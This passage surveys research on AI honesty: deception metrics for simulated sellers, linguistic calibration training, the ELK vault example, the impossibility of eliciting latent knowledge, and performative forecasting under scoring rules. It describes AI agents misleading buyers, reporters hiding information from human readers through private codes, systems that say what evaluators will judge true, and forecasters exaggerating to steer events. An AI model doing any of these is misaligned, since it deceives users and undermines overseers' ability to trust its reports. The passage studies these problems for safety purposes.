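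Measures based only on the speaker's messages miss deception like the used-car seller's. In another example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a customer asks a support agent whether a laptop has a touchscreen. The agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel" and, when the customer asks again, its "streamlined interface". The customer ends up believing that the laptop has a touchscreen, a long battery life and a light case, all of which is false. The deception count is zero because the agent never says any of this outright.

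Belief misalignment works less well for deception by silence, because it uses the listener's prior beliefs as its baseline and so doesn't penalize a speaker for leaving an existing error uncorrected. Abdulhai and colleagues present one charity conversation as deception by omission: the donor wrongly believes that the charity has a large, passionate team and has already helped 100 children, and the charity worker doesn't correct this. But the donor believed both things before the conversation began, so neither error adds to the score. The positive score of 0.25 comes entirely from the final estimate of the donor's beliefs. That estimate looks noisy, because it has the donor suddenly doubting the community kitchen that the whole conversation was about and believing in high administrative costs that nobody mentioned.

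### Training on the measure

Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as a training signal. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to act as a house seller, using about 9,700 pairs of dialogues. The most successful version used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out messages and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The task reward in the table measures how well the seller did its job.

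| Seller | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Meta's instruction-following version | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on filtered dialogues | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning against belief misalignment | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The fall from 0.49 to 0.11 is the paper's headline "77.6% reduction". Task reward also fell by about a quarter, although Abdulhai and colleagues do not consider this a significant sacrifice. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues achieved more than half of the improvement with almost no loss of reward. Asking for honesty was unreliable. A much larger Llama model did worse when told to be honest with the buyer (0.75) than with a neutral prompt (0.68).

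The percentage is hard to interpret because Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, scores in the house task mostly lay between −1 and 0.5. If the rescaling was linear, a conversation that left the buyer exactly as wrong as before would score about 0.67. The instruction-following seller, at 0.49, would then already have been leaving buyers better informed on average, and training would have made it more informative still, but without removing three quarters of its deception.

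The other weakness is the listener, because a language model estimated the buyer's beliefs for both the training reward and the final evaluation. The seller may partly have learned to score well with that model. Abdulhai and colleagues also kept the five facts independent, which excludes harder cases where one fact seems to imply another. They give the example of a buyer who hears, truthfully, that a house has many bathrooms and wrongly concludes that it has many bedrooms.

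### Scoring a text by its reader's forecasts

A year and a half earlier, Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, had trained a model on readers' probabilities instead of yes-or-no beliefs. They wanted to stop language models from stating guesses as confidently as facts. They call a model linguistically calibrated for a given reader if the reader makes calibrated forecasts after reading its text. Roughly, this means that 40 percent of the answers to which the reader gives a 40 percent probability turn out to be correct.

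Their training loop works as follows:

1. The researchers take a trivia question and its correct answer from an existing dataset. A language model turns the question into a broad request, such as "Write a paragraph about…".
2. The model in training writes a paragraph in response.
3. A reader sees the original question and the paragraph, and gives a probability to each possible answer.
4. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.
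5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that paragraphs with high rewards become more likely.

Because the logarithmic score is strictly proper, the model does best when the reader ends up with the probabilities that the model's information supports. The score therefore rewards the model for conveying uncertainty, just as it rewards a forecaster for stating it.

Band and colleagues' method is close to training on the predictive definition. It doesn't subtract the score that the reader would have had without the paragraph, but the paragraph can't change that score, so subtracting it wouldn't affect what training favours. However, the method uses real answers instead of the speaker's own probabilities, so the model loses reward for honest mistakes as well as for misleading text.

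This loop works poorly on a model that never expresses doubt, so Band and colleagues first taught theirs to express it. They had the model write many paragraphs for the same request, then asked a second model to summarise them with confidence levels that matched how often each claim appeared. If 90 percent of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5 percent gave another, the summary would give the first answer 90 percent confidence. They then fine-tuned the original model on these summaries.

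They also needed a fast reader, since people can't read every paragraph a model writes in training. They built one from two small models, one that lists the possible answers in a paragraph and another that gives each answer a probability. Because the second model handles each answer separately, its probabilities may not add up to 1, and a paragraph could earn a high reward by making it give every answer a probability close to 1. The reward therefore penalizes any total other than 1. Another penalty keeps the model being trained close to its starting point, which makes it less likely to learn tricks that work only on this reader.

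Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in this way and compared it with versions trained only to be correct. Its readers made much better calibrated forecasts, and it was at least as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers on trivia questions, and for simulated readers on science exam questions and expert biomedical questions. The calibration error was similar to that of much more knowledgeable GPT-4 systems, so a model can express its uncertainty accurately even when its knowledge is limited.

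The model also did well on a task it was not trained on, writing short biographies of 500 people. In one, it gives 75 percent confidence to the claim that the car designer Rory Byrne worked for Formula 1 teams "like Ferrari and McLaren", and expresses uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Accuracy improved partly because the model made vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. A reader trying to answer a particular question would notice the vagueness, but a check that only counts true claims does not penalise it.

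The results come from favourable conditions. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the experiment can't show what happens with a sceptical listener like the one who halves every risk estimate. Many of the model's statements also contained explicit percentages, which are easy to read off. The mathematics assumes that, given the question, the answer doesn't depend on the text. This is McCarthy's condition, and it is a safe assumption for trivia because a paragraph can't change who won a Grand Prix in 1994.

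Several later methods score a number the model states about itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and *ConfTuner* (2025) apply proper scoring rules to a model's stated confidence in its own answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a simple version. The reward is v − (p − v)², where v is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and p is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability q of being correct, the expected reward is q² − (p − q)², so the model does best by finding an answer that is likely to be right and then stating its real confidence. Without the first v, the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence in it.

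These methods are simpler than training with a reader, but they don't measure what the reader takes from the text. A model could write three paragraphs that sound certain, add "confidence: 60 percent" at the end, and be perfectly calibrated by this standard while its readers end up far too confident. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) comes closer to Band and colleagues' approach. Its method rewrites an answer with hedging phrases that match a calibrated level of confidence, and a group of language models then estimates how confident the new text sounds.

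### Answers that help another AI system

The reader in these training loops is usually another AI system, and text that helps an AI system predict things may not help people. Researchers had studied an extreme form of this problem before Band and colleagues' work, using a thought experiment about a vault.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a security camera will show under each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted videos look reassuring. Some of those videos look reassuring only because a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the system must represent the trick somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information with a "reporter", a component that reads the system's internal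 state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

People can train the reporter on simple cases where they know the answers, but two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so both have the same training loss. They differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when people most need the reporter.

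The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the largest group of winning entries, which would reward the reporter for answers that are useful to another AI system. That second system might have to guess the first one's internal state, for example, or predict what the sensors will show next. In one version, *ELK contest submission* by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, the model's predictor can learn about the world only by asking the reporter questions. A human simulator would leave out the thief's picture, so its answers should be less useful than a direct translator's.

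This method rewards the reporter for improving the forecasts of a listener, which here is a second machine. The Alignment Research Center objects that the two machines could develop a private code. The reporter could vary its wording to send the second machine extra information without changing what the sentence means to a human reader. For example, "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond's safe" might mean different things to the second machine.

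A reporter can also hide information in its answers to questions that people can't check. Suppose it answers ten such yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to each is "no" with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Ten honest answers then carry about 4.7 bits of information, because the second system could have guessed most of them. If the reporter instead uses "yes" and "no" as arbitrary symbols, it can send 10 bits about whatever the second system most needs to know. This code is more useful to the second system than the truth, so it earns more reward, but it would badly mislead a person who took the answers at face value.

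Many entrants anticipated this. Some proposed removing variations in wording or allowing only a few possible answers. Others required the answers to be consistent with one another, which makes it harder to use them as arbitrary symbols. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter might still choose among many consistent stories and send information through its choice. For instance, events on the far side of the moon have no bearing on most other questions, so the reporter could say anything about them. Researchers could leave out irrelevant questions like this one, but they can't leave out the question of whether someone has tampered with the camera, which the video also doesn't settle.

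The objection is weaker against the stronger proposals. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that the more elaborate code might be too hard to compute, and gave prizes to proposals that only this code could defeat. It wanted methods that work in the worst case, so even an unlikely failure was enough to reject a proposal.

Band and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence about a less extreme case. Their model learned from an artificial reader, and a private code would have raised that reader's score without helping anyone else. But people who read the model's paragraphs made forecasts about as well calibrated as the artificial reader's, so the model was evidently communicating in ordinary language. The penalty for moving away from the starting model probably helped. A more capable model under stronger pressure might find a code that theirs didn't. Repeating the test with human readers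 would check for this directly, but only on questions whose answers the testers know.

### Questions whose answers nobody observes

Nobody can score a forecast until they know the outcome. Friedl, Ward and colleagues study what this means for training in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They define an honest system as a sincere one, which answers each question with the value it considers most probable.

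The main example is a weather reporter, an AI system that answers questions about the weather from measured temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers see the same measurements, so they can check its answers about temperature. They can't check its answers about sunshine this way because nobody measured sunshine, although a capable system might be able to infer it.

Suppose the developers judge the answers about sunshine by making their own inference from the measurements, and are always right during training. An honest system would get full marks. So would a system that predicts what the developers will infer and says that, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. Now suppose the system moves to a region where hot, dry days are often overcast. The honest system recognises the pattern and says the sky is cloudy, while the evaluation simulator says it is sunny because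 the developers would infer sunshine.

The impossibility theorem generalises this example to evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method treats all systems that perform optimally in training alike, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof is that "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator will judge true" are different goals that require the same answers throughout training, so feedback on those answers can't distinguish them.

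A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If the system can learn to predict the mistakes, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator, because an honest system would score lower whenever the evaluator is wrong. Random mistakes do less damage, since a system that can't predict them may still score best by saying what it believes.

The predictive definition has this problem too, even though it grades forecasts against events instead of human opinions, because the grader still needs a record of the event and the record can be wrong. Friedl and colleagues mention a wind gauge that jams and always shows "no wind". If developers graded listeners' forecasts against this gauge, a speaker would do best by telling people to expect no wind, even in a gale. Similarly, in the vault example, a listener who expects the camera to show a diamond will be right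 whether or not the diamond is there.

The theorem assumes that the system and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question asks for the value of one of them, and that the system makes no errors about what it directly observes. Real systems may use concepts that don't match human ones, which would make honesty harder even to define. The companion theorem also assumes that the system's answer affects nothing except its reward, so the difficulty arises even for a speaker with no influence on events. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also cover systems without goals of their own, such as the predictor Bengio and colleagues have proposed.

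The theorem's most important assumption is that training does not favour any system over others that do equally well. The theorem therefore shows only that training may go wrong, not that it will or how often, which is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests. Real training methods tend to find some solutions more easily than others. An honest system might be simpler than one that has to model its evaluators as well as the weather, or more complicated if people's reasoning is easier to imitate than the world is to describe. Christiano and colleagues considered both possibilities and found no training method that reliably favours the honest system in the worst case.

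The theorem also does not rule out methods that look inside the system. An honest system and an evaluation simulator can give identical answers in training but compute them differently, since only the simulator has to work out what the evaluator will think. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to provide feedback that depends on more than behaviour. Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest similarly proposed penalising any reporter whose internal state would help to predict what people believe. The Center objected that a human simulator's computation could be so scrambled that nobody could find the part that models people. Neither the objection nor the theorem settles the empirical question of whether ordinary training would ever produce such a system.

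## How a score for accuracy comes to reward influence

The formula for the listener's gain, G(m), contains a single probability q because it assumes that the event is equally likely whether or not the speaker says anything. If the message can change the event, the formula needs two probabilities. Let q₀ be the probability of the event if the speaker keeps quiet, and q₁ its probability after the message. As before, b is the listener's forecast without the message and r her forecast with it. Her expected Brier loss is (b − q₀)² + q₀(1 − q₀) if the speaker keeps quiet and (r − q₁)² + q₁(1 − q₁) if he speaks. The gain therefore compares forecasts of two different worlds:

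G = [(b − q₀)² − (r − q₁)²] + [q₀(1 − q₀) − q₁(1 − q₁)]

The first bracket, the information part, is the fall in divergence. It is positive if the listener's forecast ends up closer to the real probability. The second bracket, the influence part, is the fall in entropy. It is positive if the message makes the event more predictable, and zero if the message does not affect the event.

Suppose a shopper correctly gives a probability of 0.5 that the local shop will run out of flour this week. A neighbour then tells the whole street that it certainly will. She believes him, and so do enough other people that panic buying raises the probability to 0.95. Her expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.05, although she has learned nothing about the world as it was before the rumour. The information part of this gain is −0.0025, because her old forecast was exactly right and her new one is slightly overconfident.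 The influence part is 0.2025, so a definition of honesty that uses the total gain counts the rumour as honest.

The total can also count a useful warning as dishonest. Suppose a machine has a 0.95 probability of breaking down, but the factory manager puts it at 0.8. After an engineer warns him, he has the machine serviced, which lowers the probability to 0.5, and he correctly revises his forecast to 0.5. The information part is 0.0225, because his forecast was wrong before and is right now. But the influence part is −0.2025, because the breakdown is now much harder to predict, and his expected loss rises overall from 0.07 to 0.25. An engineer whose pay depended on the accuracy of the manager's forecasts would therefore do better not to warn him.

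Counting only the information part gives the right verdict on both the rumour and the warning, but it still rewards a speaker who closes the gap between a belief and the facts by changing the facts. For example, another shopper might wrongly give the flour shortage a probability of 0.9 when it is really 0.5. The neighbour loudly agrees with her, and the panic buying raises the real probability to 0.9. Her forecast hasn't changed, but her loss falls from 0.41 to 0.09, and half of that 0.32 gain counts as information.

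Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate learning from steering in a different way, which handles this case better. They calculate what the new forecast would have lost in the old world and attribute the rest of the change to steering. The second shopper's forecast is 0.9 throughout, so she has learned nothing and the whole gain comes from steering. The drawback is that they judge every forecast by the old world. The factory manager's correct forecast of 0.5 counts as a failure of learning, because the machine would very probably have broken down if nobody had warned him.

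Both splits require q₀, and nobody can observe the world in which the speaker kept quiet once he has spoken.

### The best report for a speaker with influence

The incentive is easiest to calculate when the speaker states a probability p and the listener adopts it. The listener's loss then equals the speaker's. Since nothing the speaker says can change b or q₀, the speaker maximises the listener's gain by minimising his own expected loss. Developers already train AI forecasters on scores of this kind. *AlphaBet* (2026), for example, presents proper scoring rules as a training signal for forecasting agents. The case for these rules depends on McCarthy's assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the event.

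To see what happens without it, let the influence function be a straight line through a fixed point p*:

f(p) = p* + α(p − p*)

The number α is the strength of the speaker's influence. If α is 0.2, raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the real probability by two. Write d for p − p*, the distance between the report and the fixed point. The gap between the report and the real probability is then (1 − α)d, and the expected Brier loss is:

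(1 − α)²d² + (p* + αd)(1 − p* − αd)

= p*(1 − p*) − α(2p* − 1)d + (1 − 2α)d²

The first term is the loss from the accurate report, p*. The second is what the speaker gains by moving the event, and it grows in proportion to d. The third, which grows only with the square of d, is the net cost of exaggerating. If α is below 1/2, the loss has a single lowest point, where its derivative with respect to d is zero:

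d = α(2p* − 1) / (2(1 − 2α))

Adding p* gives the best report:

p = (2p*(1 − α) − α) / (2(1 − 2α))

If this is above 1 or below 0, the best report is 1 or 0, respectively. The table gives the results for p* = 0.7.

| Influence α | Best report | Resulting probability | Divergence | Entropy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.003 | 0.204 | 0.207 |
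| 0.3 | 0.850 | 0.745 | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.820 | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.180 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.940 | 0.004 | 0.056 | 0.060 |

Reporting 0.7 would be accurate in every row and would have an expected loss of 0.210. With α at 0.2, the speaker does slightly better by reporting 0.767, although the real probability is then only 0.713. With α at 0.4, the formula gives 1.1, so he reports that the event is certain, and its probability rises to 0.82. If p* were 0.9 instead of 0.7, he would claim certainty once α reached about 0.17. Once α reaches 1/2, the penalty for exaggerating no longer grows faster than the benefit, and he always reports 0 or 1, whichever is closer to p*.

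The last row shows why accuracy is a poor test for influence. A speaker with α at 0.8 is wrong by six points, compared with 18 points for a speaker with α at 0.4, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would trust him more. But his forecast is more accurate because he raised the probability of the event from 0.7 to 0.94, twice the increase the other speaker caused.

The formula also works when people react against a forecast. In the earlier traffic example, f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, so p* is 0.6, α is −0.5, and the best report is 0.575. A mayor who cared only about his Brier score would therefore slightly understate the risk of a jam, which would bring more drivers onto the road and raise the real probability to 0.6125. The score rewards forecasters for making the outcome more certain, and whether this takes exaggeration or understatement depends on how people react.

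Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derived the same formula in a model that also includes audits, and found a similar reversal. In a second version of the model, extreme forecasts move the event's probability towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because everyone expects her to win. Forecasters in that version do best by reporting less confidence than they have.

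### Why strictly proper rules create a stake in the outcome

A speaker who reports 0.7 has a Brier loss of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. His loss is 0.40 lower if it happens, so he has a stake in the event even if he has no other interest in it. If α is 0.2, raising his report from 0.70 to 0.71 makes the event more likely by 0.002, which lowers his expected loss by 0.0008. The exaggeration adds only 0.00006 to his expected loss, because the expected loss is almost flat around an accurate report. The first small step away from accuracy therefore lowers his expected loss overall. Chan proved that this holds under every strictly proper rule that treats an event and its opposite alike, unless the event has exactly even odds, in which case the speaker has no stake.

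*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier essay by some of the researchers who wrote the 2023 paper on honest performative predictions, explains this by comparing the forecaster to a trader. Suppose the trader can buy securities at various prices that each pay one dollar if a candidate wins an election. If he can't affect the election, he buys those priced below his probability that she will win, so the highest price he pays shows what he believes. But once he owns these securities, he gains if she wins. If buying more would improve her chances, he might do so at prices he thinks are too high, because he would lose less on the new securities than he would gain on the old ones. The highest price he pays then no longer shows what he believes.

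A different strictly proper rule would not remove the stake. Let V(q) be the expected score of an accurate report when the event has probability q, with higher scores being better. Under the Brier rule, V(q) is the entropy with its sign reversed, −q(1 − q), which is lowest at even odds. V is convex (it bends upwards) under every strictly proper rule. The expected score of any one report is a straight line when plotted against the true probability. An accurate report always gets the score on the highest line, so V is the upper edge of these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex. V can't have a straight stretch, because strict properness requires each probability to have its own best report.

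The line for a report p touches the curve at p and has the same slope there. The expected score of reporting p when the true probability is q is therefore:

S(p, q) = V(p) + V′(p)(q − p)

The slope V′(p) is the speaker's stake, the difference between the score if the event happens and the score if it does not. The penalty for a false report is the gap between the line and the curve above it, and there is a gap only because the curve bends. But a curve that bends can't be level everywhere, so some accurate forecasts must score better than others. The bend that gives a speaker without influence a reason to be accurate therefore also gives a speaker with influence a reason to change the event.

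A reader of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* asked in a comment whether some rule could make V flat, so that all accurate forecasts score the same. Such a rule would be useless. If V is constant, its slope is zero, and the formula gives every report the same score, accurate or not.

The curve's lowest point need not be at even odds. For example, a developer could take the Brier score, −(p − y)², and add a bonus of 1 if the event happens. The new rule is still strictly proper, because a speaker without influence cannot affect the bonus and still does best by reporting his real probability. But V(q) is now q², which rises as q goes from 0 to 1, so a speaker with influence always gains by making the event more likely. He would gain by raising the probability of a disaster from very low to even odds, although this makes the future less predictable. The common claim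 that scoring rules reward predictability is therefore true only of symmetric rules, such as the Brier and logarithmic scores.

### When the only accurate forecast is not the best one

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees accurate forecasts from a speaker who can influence the outcome, even if exactly one accurate forecast exists. For any such rule and any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, they construct an influence function for which p* is the only accurate forecast (the only fixed point), but a different forecast has a better expected score.

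Their proof starts with a case where every forecast makes itself true, so f(p) = p. All forecasts are then accurate, but because V is convex, at least one of them scores better than p*. They then weaken the speaker's influence very slightly, which leaves p* as the only accurate forecast and barely changes the other scores. For instance, let p* be 0.7 and α be 0.99. A report of 0.95 makes the real probability 0.9475, so the forecast is off by 0.25 percentage points. Its expected Brier loss is about 0.05, compared with 0.21 for the accurate report of 0.7.

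This shows only that bad cases exist, since the proof chooses the influence function to suit the argument. A second theorem covers typical cases. At the best report, the slope of the expected score must be zero unless the report is 0 or 1. Differentiating V(p) + V′(p)(f(p) − p) and setting the result to zero gives:

p − f(p) = f′(p) V′(p) / V″(p)

The left side is the error in the report. The right side contains the speaker's influence at that point, f′(p), his stake, V′(p), and the curvature of the rule, V″(p), which determines how quickly the penalty for misreporting grows. The error can be zero only if the influence or the stake is zero at that report. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine drawing a smooth influence function at random from a distribution that doesn't favour any particular combination of value and slope. Such a function has zero probability of being flat at its fixed point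 or of having its fixed point where the stake is zero. So the best report is almost never accurate, unless it is 0 or 1.

The theorem assumes that the speaker has influence. Its conditions exclude any distribution that gives real weight to completely flat functions, so it does not apply to a forecast of an eclipse. It also leaves out reports of 0 and 1, which can be both optimal and accurate if the announcement makes the event certain or impossible. The theorem does not show how large the error is, and an error of a hundredth of a percentage point would rarely matter.

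### How large the error can be

The formula for the error gives an upper bound when the speaker's influence has a known limit. If the slope of f never exceeds L in either direction, the error is at most L times the largest ratio of stake to curvature.

For the Brier score, that ratio is p − 1/2, so the error cannot exceed L/2. In the table above, where p* = 0.7, the speaker with α at 0.2 reports 0.767 under this score and is wrong by 0.2 × 0.267, or about five percentage points. For the logarithmic score, also shown in the table, the ratio is p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)). This never exceeds about 0.224, so the limit on the error is less than half as high.

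| Influence α | Best report, Brier | Error, Brier | Best report, log | Error, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.053 | 0.752 | 0.041 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.180 | 0.848 | 0.089 |

The logarithmic score does better mainly because reporting 1 risks an infinite loss, so a speaker will do so only if he can make the event certain.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several strictly proper rules as rewards for training language models. The rules all have the same best report, so the paper studies how their different shapes affect what a model learns from a limited number of examples. If forecasts can influence events, however, the best report differs from rule to rule, which also matters when choosing a training reward. Researchers have used this difference to design rules with a smaller ratio of stake to curvature, though these rules have other problems.

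The limits above apply to the error, p − f(p), but the distance between the report and the fixed point can be larger. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if L is below 1, this distance is at most the limit on the error divided by 1 − L. For the Brier score, that is L/(2(1 − L)), which is 0.125 when L is 0.2 and 0.5 when L is 0.5. The limit becomes useless as L approaches 1. They prove that no better guarantee is possible there, because under any strictly proper rule, some influence functions put the best report almost at the opposite end of the scale from the only fixed point. The error can still be tiny in such a case, as it was for the speaker who reported 0.95 when the fixed point was 0.7.

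Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the best report for linear influence functions with many combinations of α and p* to see how often the error comes close to its limit. For every α up to 0.5, the error reaches its limit at some value of p*. Above 0.5, the largest error shrinks because the speaker can't report a probability above 100% and the real probability follows the report more closely. For the Brier score, the largest error is 25 percentage points, which occurs when α is 0.5 and the event would otherwise have nearly even odds.

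If influence is weak, the speaker has little to gain from departing from the accurate report. The best report's expected loss is lower than the accurate one's by α²(2p* − 1)² / (4(1 − 2α)). With p* at 0.7, this difference is 0.0027 when α is 0.2, but only 0.000004 when α is 0.01, out of a total loss of 0.21. A person would have little reason to pursue so small a gain, and random variation in the scores would make it hard for a training process to detect. Few single forecasts have much influence on the event they describe. But as *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* points out, an AI system's influence may compound if it makes many forecasts.

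In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) study a firm that can influence what it predicts, such as a video platform that predicts what millions of people will watch. They define the firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that it could cause. They prove that this power sets an upper limit on how much the firm can gain by steering people instead of fitting its model to existing data. A powerful platform could, for example, reward creators for making consistent videos, so that their audience sizes are easier to predict. In their model, a monopoly can have a great deal of this power, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes may have none.

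### A simulation with five outcomes

Most questions have more than two possible answers, which gives a speaker more ways to influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes, scored by a rule equivalent to the Brier score. They represented the speaker's influence as a table with five columns, each a probability distribution over the outcomes. If the speaker announces that the third outcome is certain, the third column gives the real probabilities. If he spreads his forecast over several outcomes, the real probabilities are the average of the columns, weighted by his forecast. They generated 1,000 such tables at random and had a computer search for the best report for each. They stopped 52 searches that took longer than two minutes, which left 948.

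They measured the distance between two forecasts by squaring the difference for each outcome, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

| Distance of the best report from | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real probabilities it produces | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| The fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

A distance of 0.100 corresponds, for example, to a forecast that is seven points too high for one outcome and seven points too low for another. The theoretical limit based only on the strength of the speaker's influence was much higher, on average about 0.4 above the actual error, so with five outcomes it is a poor guide to the typical error.

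The strength of influence also predicted the error only weakly, with a correlation of 0.31. The error tended to be larger when the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal probability, and this correlation was stronger, at 0.41. The two-outcome formula would suggest this, since the speaker's stake is zero at even odds and grows as the forecast becomes more confident.

The averages depend on how the researchers generated the tables, so they are not estimates for real forecasts. Because the columns are independent, a speaker can replace the real probabilities with an unrelated set by announcing that the second outcome is certain instead of the first. Almost no real forecaster has that much power. Linear influence also excludes sudden reactions and almost always leaves a single fixed point. The simulated speaker knows exactly how the world will react and always picks the report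 with the best score. These results don't show whether trained AI systems act on this incentive.

Substantial errors appeared regularly in the simulation with randomly generated influence functions, so they don't require a specially constructed one. For a particular real forecast, the limits on the error are more useful than the simulated averages, because calculating them requires only an estimate of how strongly people will react. If a ten-point change in a public forecast would move the real probability by at most half a point, the best report under the Brier score is wrong by no more than 2.5 points.

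## Statements that come true because they were made

A small error does not prove that a forecaster has little influence, because several very different forecasts may all be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper prints a probability of p, the real probability of a run becomes:

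f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. At each of these values f(p) = p, so the newspaper can print 10%, 60% or 90% and be exactly right.

### Choosing among accurate forecasts

The table compares these three forecasts with three inaccurate ones.

| Forecast p | Resulting probability | Divergence | Entropy | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
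| 0 | 0.081 | 0.007 | 0.074 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | 0.003 | 0.185 | 0.188 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected loss, because an event with a 90% chance of happening is as predictable as one with a 10% chance. Minimising Brier loss among accurate forecasts therefore doesn't favour a bank that will probably survive over one that will probably fail. If the system can also make inaccurate forecasts, the lowest-loss report is that a run is certain, which raises the probability of a run to 94.6%. The best reassuring report, about 3%, has a higher loss of 0.078 because it still leaves an 8% chance of a run.

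The 60% forecast could not score best under any strictly proper scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an accurate forecast that lies between two other accurate forecasts always scores worse than at least one of them. This is because V, the expected score of an accurate report, bends upwards, so it is highest at one end of any range. A system that picks the best-scoring accurate forecast will always pick the highest or the lowest available.

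A developer could break the tie in the bank's favour by adding a bonus of 1 to the score whenever there is no run. The rule would still be strictly proper, and accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% would have expected scores of 0.81 and 0.01. But this would build a preference about banks into a measure of accuracy, and the developer would have to decide which outcome gets the bonus for every other question.

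Accuracy is an especially weak check in this example because readers follow the newspaper so closely. Whatever figure it prints, the real probability ends up within about eight percentage points of it, so an auditor would never find a large error, even if the system had chosen its figures at random.

The newspaper could avoid choosing by starting with some figure and repeatedly replacing it with the probability that resulted. Its forecasts would fall to 10% if it started at 59% and climb to 90% if it started at 61%. Oesterheld and colleagues think such procedures could be safer than maximising the score, since no goal guides the choice of fixed point. But the outcome then depends on accidents such as the starting figure, and may still be bad for the bank's customers.

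A forecaster's belief about an event normally settles what he should say, but here what he should believe depends on what he is about to say. If he is about to print 10%, he should believe the probability of a run is 10%, and if he is about to print 90%, he should believe it is 90%. Either forecast would be sincere and accurate. Better information wouldn't help him choose, because he already knows f exactly and f allows three answers. No fact about the bank makes one of them the honest answer, and his choice decides whether the bank will probably survive.

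### The Predict-O-Matic

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski explored this problem in a short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019). The essay *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* summarises it as the story of a forecasting system that is meant to maximise accuracy but ends up interfering with the world in unintended ways. People invest and vote based on its answers, so "if it says stocks will rise, they'll rise," and a forecast that they will fall would also come true. Its makers can't solve this by telling it to report what will happen, because what will happen depends on the report.

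The story also raises the worry that such a system would gradually push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. One character thinks of the boot stamping on a human face forever in Orwell's *1984*. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* similarly argues that trying to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous, even if it never leads to a self-fulfilling forecast.

Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that the system might not represent itself as part of the world. Its model of the world could include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, which makes accurate predictions, without identifying that machine as itself. This might remove the incentive to seek influence, but forecasts can still be self-fulfilling. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a system that only tries to make its prediction match its model of the world, where the model includes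 how people would react to the prediction. The system can settle only on a fixed point, a prediction that still matches the model after those reactions are included. In the bank example, it could settle on 90% without aiming to cause a run.

### When no forecast is accurate

In other cases, a forecaster has no accurate answer to give. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified forecast of Covid-19. Policymakers impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%. Distancing keeps cases low, and without it there are many. Any forecast above 50% therefore brings the real probability down to zero, while any forecast of 50% or less leaves it at 100%. Boeken and colleagues note that this problem is sometimes called "the prophet's dilemma".

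The Brier score is a poor guide here. The forecast with the lowest loss is exactly 50%, which prompts no measures, so an outbreak follows and the loss is 0.25. A forecast of 51% would prevent the outbreak, but its loss is 0.26. A speaker who minimised Brier loss would therefore forecast 50% and allow the outbreak.

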